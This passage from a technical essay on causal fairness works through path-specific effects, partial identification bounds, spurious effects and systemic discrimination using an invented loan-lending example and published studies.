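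The kite graph can make a path-specific effect unidentifiable even without hidden causes. In this graph, a mediator lies on a path in π and also has another route to the decision that belongs to no path in π. The mediator is called a recanting witness because it must take one value along π and a different value along the other route. *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2018) uses Avin and colleagues' theorem that, without hidden common causes, a path-specific effect for the whole population is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness.

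The loan graph has no witness, because each path leaves race by its own arrow and the paths meet only at the decision. Income becomes a witness if it influences where people live. To measure indirect discrimination, we then need both the income each person would have under S = 1, which influences zip code, and the income they would have under S = 0, which the lender uses. We know from the data the share of high incomes in each group, 40% and 60%, but not the share of people who would have a high income under both values of S. That share could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

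How much this matters depends on the lender's rule. If the rule adds a contribution from zip code to one from income, the unknown share cancels and we can compute the effect exactly. Suppose the lender also gives an extra 0.2 for having both a high income and a good zip code, and that a high income raises the chance of a good zip code by 0.3. The indirect effect then has a range of width 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, so it can still be known to within a couple of percentage points even though it is unidentifiable in general.

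The w graph arises when the known facts contradict the intervention. For example, we know the zip code of an applicant in group 0 and ask which zip code the same applicant would have in group 1. In a drawing of both worlds, arrows run from the applicant's actual race and background factor to the real zip code, and from the same background factor and the new value of race to the hypothetical one. These four arrows form a W. We again know how common each zip code is in each world, but not how often each pair of real and hypothetical zip codes occurs in the same person.

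Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, state that in graphs without hidden common causes, the effect used to test counterfactual fairness is unidentifiable exactly when the known facts include a mediator between S and the decision. This criterion misses some unidentifiable effects. In the loan example, repayment is not a mediator, because it doesn't influence the lender, but it is evidence about income. If we know only that a disadvantaged applicant would repay, the effect of race along all paths can be anything from 0.293 to 0.365. The proof starts from a graph in which mediators influence nothing outside the causal paths, and the general theorem does not account for graphs in which they do.

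### The grid without hidden common causes

The table below uses 0 as the reference value throughout. The group measure covers everyone with a poor zip code and a high income, and the individual measures cover only the disadvantaged applicants in that group (S = 0, Z = 0, M = 1). The error rates cover disadvantaged applicants who would repay.

| Notion | Identifiable? | Value in the loan example |
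|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Yes | 0.38 |
| Direct discrimination, population or one group | Yes | 0.16 |
| Indirect discrimination, population or one group | Unless there is a recanting witness | 0.08 |
| Group direct discrimination, with S left out of O | Not in general | 0.100 to 0.178 |
| Individual direct discrimination | Yes | 0.10 |
| Individual indirect discrimination | Not in general | 0.114 to 0.20 |
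| Counterfactual fairness | Not if a known feature is a mediator | 0.029 to 0.50 |
| Counterfactual error rate, direct | Yes | 0.16 |
| Counterfactual error rate, through zip code | Only if the outcome carries no information about the mediators in π | 0.08 |

The direct measures are the easiest to compute. For people whose actual group is the reference value, we only need to look up how the lender treats members of the other group with the same features. Group direct discrimination is the exception because Wu and colleagues leave S out of O, which leaves only a range. Adding S = 0 to the facts, as before, reduces the range to a single number, 0.10.

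Individual indirect discrimination is harder to compute from data because it always involves a known mediator that the intervention changes. The data allow a range of values, whose ends are the values already found under the threshold equations and the alternative equation for zip codes. Even the lower end exceeds 0.1, so an auditor with a tolerance of 0.1 can fail the lender for this applicant without knowing the equations.

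### The grid with hidden common causes

What a hidden common cause does depends on which variables it connects:

- **Race and a mediator.** The total effect is no longer identifiable from the graph, because there is now a bow between race and, say, zip code.
- **Two mediators.** The total and direct effects survive, because both use zip code and income under the same value of S. The effect through zip code alone needs one person's zip code under S = 1 and income under S = 0, which are now dependent in an unknown way. (Our lender's rule adds the two contributions, so the answer happens to stay at 0.08.)
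- **A mediator and the decision.** Direct discrimination stops being identifiable too. Among people with the same income, the two groups may differ in the hidden factor, and we would mistake its influence for that of race.

The last case cannot arise if the decision-maker is a program and we have all its inputs. We can then still measure direct discrimination for the reference group by rerunning the program.

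Conditioning on more facts can also make an effect unidentifiable. Malinsky and colleagues give a graph with a hidden variable in which a path-specific effect is identifiable for the whole population but not within subgroups defined by a variable C. Their procedure finds a formula for a conditional path-specific effect whenever one exists. It only covers conditions on values after the change in S, so it does not directly determine which effects are identifiable in the cells of the grid where the facts contradict the intervention.

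### The range for one loan applicant

The values 0.029 and 0.50 come from classifying people by how their zip code and income could respond. Whatever the background factors are, a person's zip code can respond to race in only four ways, and income likewise has only four possible responses. The table gives the share of people of each type.

| Response to race | Zip code | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Poor zip code or low income in either group | 0.3 − r | 0.4 − q |
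| Good or high only in group 1 | 0.4 + r | 0.2 + q |
| Good or high only in group 0 | r | q |
| Good or high in either group | 0.3 − r | 0.4 − q |

The data determine two sums in each column. For zip codes, the last two rows must add up to 0.3, the share of good zip codes in group 0, and the second and fourth rows must add up to 0.7, the share in group 1. One number in each column is left undetermined. Since no share can be negative, r is between 0 and 0.3, and q is between 0 and 0.4.

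Our applicant has a poor zip code in group 0, which leaves the first two types. The chance of a good zip code in group 1 is therefore (0.4 + r)/0.7. The applicant also has a high income, which leaves the last two types, and the chance of keeping it is (0.4 − q)/0.4. The gap is

0.2 + 0.4 × (0.4 + r)/0.7 + 0.3 × (0.4 − q)/0.4 − 0.4

It is smallest (0.029) when r = 0 and q = 0.4, and largest (0.50) when r = 0.3 and q = 0. The two earlier answers for this applicant, 0.329 (r = q = 0) and 0.26 (r = 0.09, q = 0.16), lie in between.

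| Zip code | Income | Share of disadvantaged applicants | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Low | 42% | 0.429 to 0.80 |
| Poor | High | 28% | 0.029 to 0.50 |
| Good | Low | 18% | 0 to 0.60 |
| Good | High | 12% | −0.40 to 0.30 |

The average gap is 0.38 for every r and q, so the gaps for the four profiles cannot all be at their lowest values at once. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lender certainly violates counterfactual fairness for applicants with a poor zip code and a low income. For the other 58% of applicants, the data do not determine whether it does. If we require a gap of exactly zero, the lender certainly violates counterfactual fairness for everyone with a poor zip code.

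### The linear programme

Wu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. They take the idea from Balke and Pearl (1994), who in *Counterfactual Probabilities* showed how to bound counterfactuals when the equations are unknown, and extend it to effects that combine chosen paths with known facts. For the loan example without repayment, it works as follows:

1. **List the response functions.** A response function says which value a variable takes for each combination of its direct causes. A binary variable with one binary cause has four, as in the table above. The decision has three binary causes, which have eight combinations, so it has 2⁸ = 256.
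2. **Give every type of person an unknown probability.** A type is one value for race and one response function for each other variable. There are 2 × 4 × 4 × 256 = 8,192 types.
3. **Make the types match the data.** Each type produces one combination of race, zip code, income and decision. For each of the 16 combinations, the probabilities of the types that produce it must add up to its observed share.
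4. **Write down the PCE.** Keep only the types that match the known facts o. For each, work out the decision with S changed along π and the decision under the reference value, and take the difference. Weight the differences by the types' probabilities and divide by P(o).
5. **Find the smallest and largest PCE** that satisfy the constraints.

The constraints and the PCE are both weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, so step 5 is a pair of linear programmes, which standard software solves exactly.

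The resulting bounds are as tight as possible, because each is the effect's value in some model that fits the data. A background factor can affect a variable only by selecting one of that variable's response functions, so the list of response functions covers every model, however complicated its equations. If the effect is identifiable, the lower and upper bounds are equal.

As written, the programme allows any response function to occur together with any other, which means allowing hidden common causes everywhere. If we assume there are none, the probability of a type is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and products of unknowns are not linear. Wu and colleagues point out that only the variables that cause the trouble need response functions. We can insert observed probabilities for the rest, which is why the calculation for our applicant needed two columns of four unknowns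 instead of 8,192. It stayed linear because the lender's rule for group 1 adds the contributions of zip code and income. If the rule multiplied them, we would have had to multiply one unknown by another.

Without such shortcuts, the problem grows rapidly. Adding a fourth binary input to the decision raises the number of response functions from 256 to 65,536. If zip code had ten values instead of two, three inputs would give 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. NeurIPS reviewers considered this growth a severe limit, along with the requirements that every variable be discrete and that someone supply the graph.

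### The 2019 experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with four binary variables: S, two mediators W and A, and the decision. On one dataset, in which all background factors were independent, they compared their bounds with those of two earlier papers. The first row of the table covers the whole population, and the other rows cover people with particular features.

| Effect | True value | Earlier bounds | 2019 bounds |
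|---|---|---|---|
| Along S → Ŷ and S → W → A → Ŷ | 0.1793 | −0.2605 to 0.2656 | 0.1772 to 0.1836 |
| All paths, profile 1 | 0.3438 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 |
| All paths, profile 2 | −0.0557 | −0.4383 to −0.0212 | −0.0783 to −0.0212 |
| All paths, profile 3 | 0.2318 | −0.1192 to 0.2979 | 0.1282 to 0.2847 |
| All paths, profile 4 | 0.0800 | −0.2101 to 0.2070 | 0.0110 to 0.1499 |

With τ = 0.1, the new bounds settle three cases that the old ones left open. The effects in the first row and for profile 3 are certainly too large, and the effect for profile 2 is certainly small enough. Profiles 1 and 4 remain undecided.

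Wu and colleagues describe the first row as a measurement of indirect discrimination, but its path set includes the direct arrow S → Ŷ. So by their own definition, it mixes direct and indirect discrimination, and a lender that used only S could produce the same figure. This does not affect the comparison of the two bounding methods.

The earlier bounds are loose because they leave out useful data. For the path-specific effect, Zhang and colleagues replace the unknown part of the formula with the highest or lowest approval probability for any combination of mediator values, however rare. Wu, Zhang and Wu bound counterfactual fairness in a similar way. For our loan applicant, their method uses the best and worst approval rates in group 1, 90% and 20%, and gives a gap between −0.20 and 0.50. It doesn't use the fact that 70% of group 1 has a good zip code, which rules out a negative gap.

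The same paper also uses its bounds to repair predictors. It changes a classifier's decisions with as little loss of accuracy as possible while keeping the largest effect compatible with the data within τ. This protects applicants under every model that fits the data, but some accuracy is lost guarding against models that are false. Tighter bounds rule out more of these models and so reduce the loss.

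The improvement is smaller on the Adult data than on the artificial data. Wu and colleagues reduced the Adult data to seven binary attributes and bounded the effect of sex along all paths for eight groups defined by age, education and marital status.

| Group | Earlier bounds | 2019 bounds | Verdict with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 to 0.295 | 0.150 to 0.194 | Unfair (previously undecided) |
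| 1 | −0.131 to 0.109 | −0.131 to 0.109 | Undecided |
| 2 | 0.188 to 0.321 | 0.251 to 0.289 | Unfair |
| 3 | −0.036 to 0.098 | −0.036 to 0.098 | Fair |
| 4 | 0.168 to 0.529 | 0.442 to 0.529 | Unfair |
| 5 | −0.163 to 0.198 | −0.073 to 0.198 | Undecided |
| 6 | 0.129 to 0.469 | 0.394 to 0.469 | Unfair |
| 7 | −0.181 to 0.159 | 0.001 to 0.159 | Undecided |

The new bounds narrow several ranges a great deal but change only one verdict, so they are more useful for judging the size of an effect than for deciding whether it exceeds the tolerance.

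All of this assumes that there are no hidden common causes. In a second artificial dataset, Wu and colleagues included one, and bounded the effect along the same two paths for four profiles:

| Profile | True value | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1507 | −0.4548 to 0.5452 |
| 2 | −0.0928 | −0.5565 to 0.4435 |
| 3 | 0.0561 | −0.5065 to 0.4935 |
| 4 | 0.0548 | −0.4598 to 0.5402 |

Every range is exactly 1 wide. Since the reference rate for each profile is known, this means the changed rate could take any value from 0% to 100%. Wu and colleagues present it as validation that the true values fall inside the bounds, but any possible value would. When hidden causes may act on everything, the method is correct to give bounds on the effect for individuals that are no tighter than the observed approval rate implies.

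### Narrowing the range with assumptions

We can bound an effect more tightly if we know which variables a hidden cause affects. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives an example in which X influences W, W influences Y, and a hidden cause affects X and W but not Y. The effect of X on Y is then between −0.080 and 0.120. If the hidden cause may also affect Y, the range widens to −0.480 to 0.520.

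Knowing the inputs of the program being audited can narrow the bounds. Suppose hidden causes connect race, zip code and income in our loan example but do not directly affect the lender's decision. The total effect is then between −0.01 and 0.59, compared with −0.31 to 0.69 in the bow graph. The range for our applicant becomes −0.20 to 0.50, which happens to match the older bounds.

Bellot's main result gives conditions under which a single linear programme finds the tightest possible range. It covers graphs in which each cluster of variables joined by hidden causes has at most two such causes, and one can check the conditions on the graph before calculating anything. A variable keeps its observed probabilities if it has no hidden causes and the question involves it in only one world, much like the shortcut in the 2019 paper. When a question requires multiplying two unknown distributions,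 the problem usually stops being linear. The accompanying software, partialid, then switches to a slower method and reports whether its range is tight.

Sensitivity analysis allows hidden causes but limits their strength. The analyst computes the range of values the effect could take under one limit, then repeats the calculation with other limits to find how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) bounds direct, indirect and spurious effects in this way. The limit can take several forms. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) restricts how much a hidden factor changes a person's chance of receiving a treatment, and contrasts this with earlier work that restricts differences in average outcomes.

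Bellot considers a randomised offer that encourages people to enrol in a programme, where the probability of interest is between 0.215 and 0.468. Assuming a threefold limit on the odds ratio for enrolment narrows this range to between 0.251 and 0.370. The number three is hard to defend because it describes a factor that nobody has measured.

Other assumptions concern how individuals respond. Suppose that nobody would have a worse zip code or a lower income in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. Then r and q are both zero, and our applicant's gap is exactly 0.329. This kind of assumption is called monotonicity. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lets analysts compare it with real trials as a way to narrow a range, but labels it an assumption because no trial can measure the quantity it sets to zero.

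The assumption may well be false here. Some people in the advantaged group might live in a poor neighbourhood to be near family, but would have lived elsewhere had they been in the other group. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes keeping two parts of a model separate: the effects of interventions, which experiments can typically test, and the choice of how one person's outcomes under different interventions are related, which experiments cannot test. In the loan example, r and q represent that choice. An auditor who reports 0.329 should also report the assumption r = q = 0.

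### What experiments can measure

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, determine which counterfactual quantities can be measured by experiment; researchers had long believed that none could. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates why some cannot: they require two versions of the same mechanism for one individual.

An experiment can sample individual direct discrimination. We take real disadvantaged applicants, leave their zip codes and incomes unchanged, and tell the lender that they are advantaged, so each applicant has only one zip code, one income and one decision. No experiment can sample individual indirect discrimination, because it requires both the zip code an applicant has and the one the same applicant would have had in the other group. The same is true of an effect with a recanting witness, which requires two incomes for one person.

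Indirect discrimination in the whole population passes the test when there is no witness. The experiment would require landlords and estate agents to treat people as advantaged while employers and the lender treated the same people as disadvantaged. Nobody could run this experiment on a housing market, but it is logically possible, unlike the one for individual indirect discrimination.

Experiments also cannot establish exactly how many people an effect harms. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, define the share of people who end up worse off through the direct path and the share who end up worse off through the indirect path. In their example, a treatment harms nobody overall because the indirect path cancels the direct path's harm for half the population, and the reverse happens for the other half. Their method uses the distributions of the two outcomes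 to find the tightest range for each share. It calculates ranges separately for people with different characteristics and then averages them, which gives a narrower range than pooling everyone first.

The same reasoning gives a tighter upper bound on the probability of individual unfairness than the one from Chikahara and colleagues. For the zip code path, the approval rates are 28% and 36%, and their bound is 0.88. But a decision can change only if the lender approves the applicant in at least one of the two cases, so the probability is at most 0.28 + 0.36 = 0.64.

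### If the graph is wrong

Every range so far depends on the graph being correct. It covers uncertainty about the equations but not about the arrows, so a wrong graph can produce a narrow range that excludes the true value. In the teacher example, an analyst who left out the neighbourhood and assumed no hidden causes would calculate a total effect of zero, when the true effect is 8.6 percentage points.

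Sometimes the data contradict the graph. The loan graph implies that zip code and income are unrelated among people of the same race. If they are related, no model with this graph fits the data. Bellot's method then reports that the problem has no solution, but we cannot determine from the data how to repair the graph.

Suppose 20% of disadvantaged applicants have both a good zip code and a high income, instead of the 12% that the graph predicts, and everything else about the lender and the two groups' rates stays the same. At least three graphs could explain this:

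| Relationship | Paths that count as indirect discrimination | Indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Income influences zip code | race → zip code → loan, race → income → zip code → loan | 0.080 |
| Zip code influences income | race → zip code → loan, race → zip code → income → loan | 0.126 |
| They share a hidden cause | race → zip code → loan | 0.080 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the lender fails only if zip code influences income, perhaps because good neighbourhoods have better schools or more jobs. The total effect is 0.38 and the direct effect is 0.16 in all three graphs. To compute these two effects, we need to know which variables are mediators and that nothing hidden interferes with race or the decision, but not how the mediators influence each other. The finer distinctions in the grid need a more detailed graph, and mistakes in that detail affect them first.

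Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, account for uncertainty about the causal graph. An algorithm finds the graphs that are compatible with the data, and the analyst removes those that contradict what is known about the subject. For each remaining graph, the method draws many possible values of the fairness measure, given the data. It pools the values from all the graphs and reports an interval that contains, say, 95% of them. On the COMPAS data, changing race to African-American had a positive spurious effect on the risk score, and changing age from young to old had a negative direct effect.

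Pooling values across graphs can produce an interval that misses the true value even when the correct graph is on the list. If forty graphs remain and only one is correct, that graph supplies 2.5% of the values, and a 95% interval can cut off all of them at one end. An auditor can avoid this by reporting a separate range for each graph, so that a critic who favours a particular graph can find its result.

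## Disparities the definition leaves out, and other ways to organise the notions

Some disparities do not appear in any PCE, even if the auditor has the correct graph and knows every equation. The extreme case is the earlier company that hires on education alone, and so hires every non-believer and no believers. Zhang and Bareinboim present it as a lawsuit by a rejected applicant. Believers also tend to live near their places of worship, so the company might be discriminating through addresses. An expert witness tests for total, direct and indirect effects and finds none. In a simulation with 5,000 applicants, the estimated total effect was −0.014 and the natural direct effect 0.015.

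Every PCE is zero here, whatever π and O we choose. A PCE compares the same people under two settings of S, and this company would make the same decision about each person under both.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove a more general result. They write a comparison as P(ŷ_{C1} | E1) − P(ŷ_{C0} | E0), where C is a hypothetical setting of S and E is the set of facts that selects the people. Any such comparison splits into two parts:

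[P(ŷ_{C1} | E1) − P(ŷ_{C0} | E1)] + [P(ŷ_{C0} | E1) − P(ŷ_{C0} | E0)]

The first bracket compares the same people under two hypothetical settings, while the second compares different people under the same setting. A PCE has the same facts o in both terms, so it is always a comparison of the first kind. A common cause acts before S does, so its influence appears only in the second bracket.

### The spurious effect and the explanation formula

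Zhang and Bareinboim measure what the PCE misses with the counterfactual spurious effect:

SE(s0→s1) = P(ŷ_{s0} | s1) − P(ŷ | s0)

This is the difference between the two groups that would remain if everyone had S = s0. In the hiring example, with non-belief as s0, it is 0 − 1 = −1, because the company would still reject everyone who is now a believer.

With DE and IE for the counterfactual direct and indirect effects, their "causal explanation formula" splits the plain disparity into three parts:

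P(ŷ | s1) − P(ŷ | s0) = DE(s0→s1 | s0) − IE(s1→s0 | s0) − SE(s1→s0)

It has the same structure as their later formula for error rates, but does not condition on the true outcome. A second version starts from the other group: SE(s0→s1) + IE(s0→s1 | s1) − DE(s1→s0 | s1). Both versions hold for any equations and any background factors.

In the teacher example, the observed firing rates are equal, so the parts have to cancel. For teachers with low-level classes, the direct effect is +2.85 percentage points and the spurious effect is −2.85. If we start from the teachers with high-level classes, these effects are +14.4 and −14.4.

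The spurious effect in the loan example is zero only because the graph has an arrow from race to zip code. An analyst who thinks that race does not cause where people live, and that both go back to family history, would replace that arrow with a double-headed one. This choice is realistic, because Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a variable that the protected attribute does not influence. The split would then change even though the lender and the data stay the same.

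| Whom the rate describes | Race influences zip code | Race and zip code share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged applicants as they are | 28% | 28% |
| The same people, if the lender treats them as advantaged | 44% (+16, direct) | 44% (+16, direct) |
| The same people, if their mediators change too | 66% (+22, indirect) | 50% (+6, indirect) |
| Advantaged applicants as they are | 66% (0, spurious) | 66% (+16, spurious) |

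In the last column, no causal path runs through zip code. The redlining effect under PC fairness is therefore zero, although the lender rewards good zip codes exactly as before. The total effect also falls, from 0.38 to 0.26. I think this is the formula's most serious practical weakness, because the graph that hides the redlining looks plausible. *Causal Humility* (2026) warns more generally that different causal structures can change which variables appear to transmit the effect of a protected attribute. An auditor can at least compare the effect on one group with the raw gap in approval rates and investigate any difference.

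We can judge whether a spurious effect is discrimination only by looking at the variable that produces it. Zhang and Bareinboim call such an effect "spurious discrimination" and count it as a form of indirect discrimination. The effects in their example and ours are both spurious, but the company in their example has a legitimate reason to want educated employees, whereas our lender learns nothing about repayment from the zip code once it knows the income.

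Berarducci and colleagues therefore divide the spurious effect among the common causes. In their second graph for the Adult data, the variable "relationship" contributes 0.1685 and native country contributes −0.0002, for a total spurious effect of 0.1683. The method adds the common causes one at a time, and Berarducci and colleagues could not show that the order has no effect on the result.

### Which measure detects which mechanism

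Zhang and Bareinboim summarise the abilities of the existing measures and their own in a table:

| Measure | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain disparity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural direct effect | Yes | No | No |
| Controlled direct effect | Yes | No | No |
| Quantitative input influence (how much an input affects a program's output) | Yes | No | No |
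| Natural indirect effect | No | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual direct effect | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactual indirect effect | No | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual spurious effect | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the measure can respond to the mechanism, so a nonzero value is evidence that at least one mechanism marked "Yes" in that row is present. A value of zero is weaker evidence that none is present, because influences can cancel. In a second simulation, the plain disparity was only 0.009, although the direct and indirect effects each had a magnitude of about 0.8.

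The formula can also help to choose a remedy. In a third simulation, the plain disparity was 0.352, of which 0.231 was spurious, 0.075 direct and 0.046 indirect. (The paper's printed sum swaps the spurious and indirect figures, but its results for the remedies show the correct assignment.) Zhang and Bareinboim subtract one part at a time and conclude that removing the spurious mechanism would help most, leaving a disparity of only 0.121.

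When a rule contains products, the gap that remains after removing the direct part can depend on which group's rule the lender applies to everybody. In the original loan graph, subtracting the direct part leaves 22 percentage points, which is the gap under the rule for group 1. The gap under the rule for group 0 is 14 points, and predicting it requires the second version of the formula.

They also apply the formula to affirmative action, which American courts require to be "narrowly tailored". They call a policy that can change only the direct effect narrowly tailored if the compensating direct effect is no larger than the disparity left by the indirect and spurious mechanisms. A larger effect would put the other group at a disadvantage. The lender described earlier, which marked down advantaged applicants by 14 points to offset a 14-point disparity from zip codes and incomes, is exactly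 at this limit. The definition applies whether or not the remaining disparity is justified, even though 6 of those 14 points came through income.

### Notions that no choice of paths and facts can produce

Demographic parity compares P(ŷ | s1) with P(ŷ | s0). These are observed rates for different people, so the difference between them includes the influence of whatever else distinguishes the groups. This difference equals a PCE only when its spurious part is zero.

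The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing S while an intervention holds every other variable at a chosen value. In the loan example, it is 0.10 if everyone is given a poor zip code and 0.30 if everyone is given a good one. Individual direct discrimination gives the same numbers, but the two measures can differ when a human makes the decision. Suppose a loan officer also notices savings, which are not in the data, and savings influence where people live. Applicants who live in a good zip code then have more savings than average. The controlled effect moves everyone into a good zip code, including people with little saved. A PCE intervenes only on S, so it can only select the people who already live there. If the effect of race on the officer's decision depends on savings, the two measures will differ.

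In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) intervene on the proxy and leave S alone. A predictor is free of "proxy discrimination" if the distribution of predictions stays the same whatever value the proxy is set to. Our lender would approve 30% of applicants if everyone had a poor zip code and 60% if everyone had a good one, so the effect of zip code is 0.30, while the PCE along the zip code path is 0.08. If race had only a tiny influence on zip codes, the PCE would be tiny too, but the effect of the zip code itself would still be 0.30. The proxy criterion is therefore a stricter test of the lender's rule, but it is less useful for measuring how much a racial group loses.

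Other notions treat the decision as the cause. "Principal fairness", proposed by Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang, sorts people by how the decision would affect them. For example, some defendants would reoffend only if released, some would reoffend in any case, and some never would. Within each type, the decision must not depend on race.

Counterfactual equalized odds, which Rho and colleagues list among the definitions inspired by counterfactuals, requires equal error rates across groups among people who would have the same outcome under one fixed decision. For example, the outcome could be whether a defendant would reoffend if released. PC fairness cannot express either condition, because O contains only what actually happened and the hypothetical part concerns only S.

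The loan example shows a second obstacle. Its variable Y already describes what an applicant would do with a loan, so counterfactual equalized odds coincides with ordinary equalized odds. The gap of 37.5 percentage points among applicants who would repay is still a difference between two groups of people, but a PCE describes only one group at a time.

### Causal Fairness Analysis

The main rival to PC fairness as a way of organising these notions is Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis*. They start from the plain disparity and look for measures that explain it. They require two things of those measures:

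- A measure of a mechanism must be zero whenever that mechanism is absent.
- If all the measures are zero, the plain disparity must be zero too.

The plain disparity does not meet the first requirement for any single mechanism, because any of the three can produce it. PCEs meet the first requirement but not the second, as the hiring example shows.

Their "standard fairness model" is a graph with four groups of variables: the protected attribute, the common causes, the mediators and the outcome. A double-headed arrow may join the protected attribute to the common causes, but the basic version allows no other hidden causes between groups. The model doesn't restrict the arrows inside a group.

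In the Broward County example, the tool classifies non-white defendants as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white ones. The analyst groups age and gender as common causes, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. The analyst does not need to know, for example, how juvenile offences affect later ones.

The measures vary by mechanism, which can be direct, indirect or spurious, and by population, which ranges from everyone, through people with a particular value of S or particular features, to a single person with known background factors. These two axes resemble the columns and rows of the PC fairness grid, with an extra column for spurious effects. That column becomes empty once we know a person's common causes, because under the standard graph they account for the whole spurious association.

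For the whole population, Plečko and Bareinboim measure the spurious part by subtracting the observed probability from the probability under intervention, P(ŷ_s) − P(ŷ | s). This is 13.0 − 5.8 = 7.2 points for teachers with low-level classes and 4.4 − 5.8 = −1.4 points for those with high-level classes. The plain disparity is the total effect plus the second figure minus the first, or 8.6 − 1.4 − 7.2 = 0.

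A "fairness map" then connects the measures along both axes. It shows which measures add up to others, and which must be zero when others are. For instance, if the direct effect is zero for every kind of person, it is zero for the population, but the reverse is false. Similarly, counterfactual fairness implies a zero total effect, but not vice versa.

| | PC fairness | Causal Fairness Analysis |
|---|---|---|
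| Starting point | A choice of paths and known facts | The plain disparity between groups |
| Mechanisms | Any set of causal paths | Direct, indirect and spurious |
| Parts add up to the plain disparity | Not in general | Yes |
| Graph required | Enough arrows to trace the chosen paths | Only the four groups |
| Decision among the known facts | No | Allowed |

The last row means that Plečko and Bareinboim's general comparison can describe applicants whom the lender rejected, which PC fairness cannot.

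The simpler graph gives a coarser answer. For our lender, the standard graph gives an indirect effect of 0.22 or 0.14, depending on the reference value, and both figures combine redlining with the influence of income. But the coarser answer is also safer, because only the finer effect through zip code changed across the three earlier graphs, which related zip code and income in different ways. I would use the standard graph first, and draw the finer paths only if the indirect effect is large enough to matter.

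### Uses and revisions in 2025 and 2026

The standard graph is now a common starting point. *FairCauseSyn* (2025) uses it to evaluate synthetic data produced with the help of a language model, with clinical decisions as an example outcome. Berarducci and colleagues built their automatic reporting tool on it. Rho and colleagues derive bounds on the graph's direct, indirect and spurious effects when the data do not determine them.

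Generative AI required a larger change. A lender's predictor replaces only the equation for the decision and takes zip codes and incomes from the real world, but a language model that writes whole applicant profiles replaces the equations for zip codes and incomes too. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) decomposes the gap between the real disparity and the model's disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Plečko then divides each part into three, according to whether the change comes from the model's version of the outcome, of the mediators, or of the protected attribute and common causes. The paper applies the method to race and substance abuse, race and chronic disease, and sex and income.

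Suppose a model generates loan applicants and copies the lender's rule perfectly, but gives good zip codes to 20% of the disadvantaged group and 80% of the advantaged group, instead of 30% and 70%. The gap in approval rates rises from 38 to 44 percentage points. The indirect part rises from 22 to 30, but the direct part falls from 16 to 14. The direct part falls because race affects the lender's decision more when the zip code is good, and fewer of the generated disadvantaged applicants have a good one. An auditor who looked only at the direct effect might wrongly conclude that the model's rule depends less on race than the lender's does.

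*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* brings the rival framework closer to a free choice of paths. For each generated attribute, the user lists the variables that count as business necessities, and a causal path is allowed if it contains at least one of them. If the loan graph had an added arrow from income to zip code, listing income would allow both race → income → loan and race → income → zip code → loan. PC fairness counts the second path as indirect discrimination.

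No list of variables can allow the first of these paths while forbidding both the second and the direct path. PC fairness can express that choice, but income then becomes a recanting witness, so in general we cannot compute the effect from data. To avoid this problem, the 2026 method requires that whenever the protected attribute influences a direct cause of a listed variable, the user lists that cause too. Under the paper's assumptions, this condition is sufficient for computing the allowed effects, but it limits which paths the user can choose.

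Most of these measures compare two values of S, so a thorough audit of an attribute like age would have to compare every pair of ages. In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) use rates of change instead. On the path age → prior offences → risk score, they multiply the rate at which prior offences change with age by the rate at which the score changes with prior offences. The path passes if the product is zero for every age and every setting of the background factors.

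If every causal path satisfies the path condition, the direct and indirect effects are zero between any two ages. Requiring this of every path is stricter than requiring a PCE of zero for several paths together, because one path's influence can no longer cancel another's. On allowed paths, Edström and colleagues require the predictor's rates of change to match those in the real process. The path condition alone does not remove spurious effects.

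### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Economists have developed a scheme that starts with decisions instead of paths. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) study how discrimination in one decision contributes to disparities in another. For example, a teacher's bias may affect a pupil's education and therefore a later job application.

Their definitions use a "reference qualification", which is whatever makes two people equally qualified for the purposes of the study:

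- **Direct discrimination** occurs when a decision-maker treats members of two groups differently although everything else the decision-maker sees is the same.
- **Total discrimination** is the difference between the average decisions for the two groups among people with the same reference qualification.
- **Systemic discrimination** is the part of this difference that remains if the decision-maker applies one group's rule to both groups.

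Total discrimination is the sum of average direct discrimination and systemic discrimination. As in Pearl's decomposition, there are two ways to split the total into these parts, and they can give the parts different shares.

The choice of qualification can reverse a finding. In an invented example, Bohren and colleagues describe three economists who study recommendations for cancer screening, each correctly measuring a different quantity. The first compares black and white patients with identical files and finds that doctors recommend screening slightly less often for white patients. The second compares patients who gave a nurse the same medical history and finds a slight advantage for white patients, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a large advantage for white patients, because their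 families have had more contact with doctors and so know more about their medical history.

The loan example shows how closely PC fairness matches this scheme. The table averages the direct part over disadvantaged applicants' features, and its last column gives the nearest PCE for the disadvantaged group, with 0 as the reference value.

| Reference qualification | Total | Direct | Systemic | Nearest PCE |
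|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good zip code and high income | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | Direct path, with S, zip code and income known: 0.30 |
| High income | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Direct and zip code paths, with S and income known: 0.32 |
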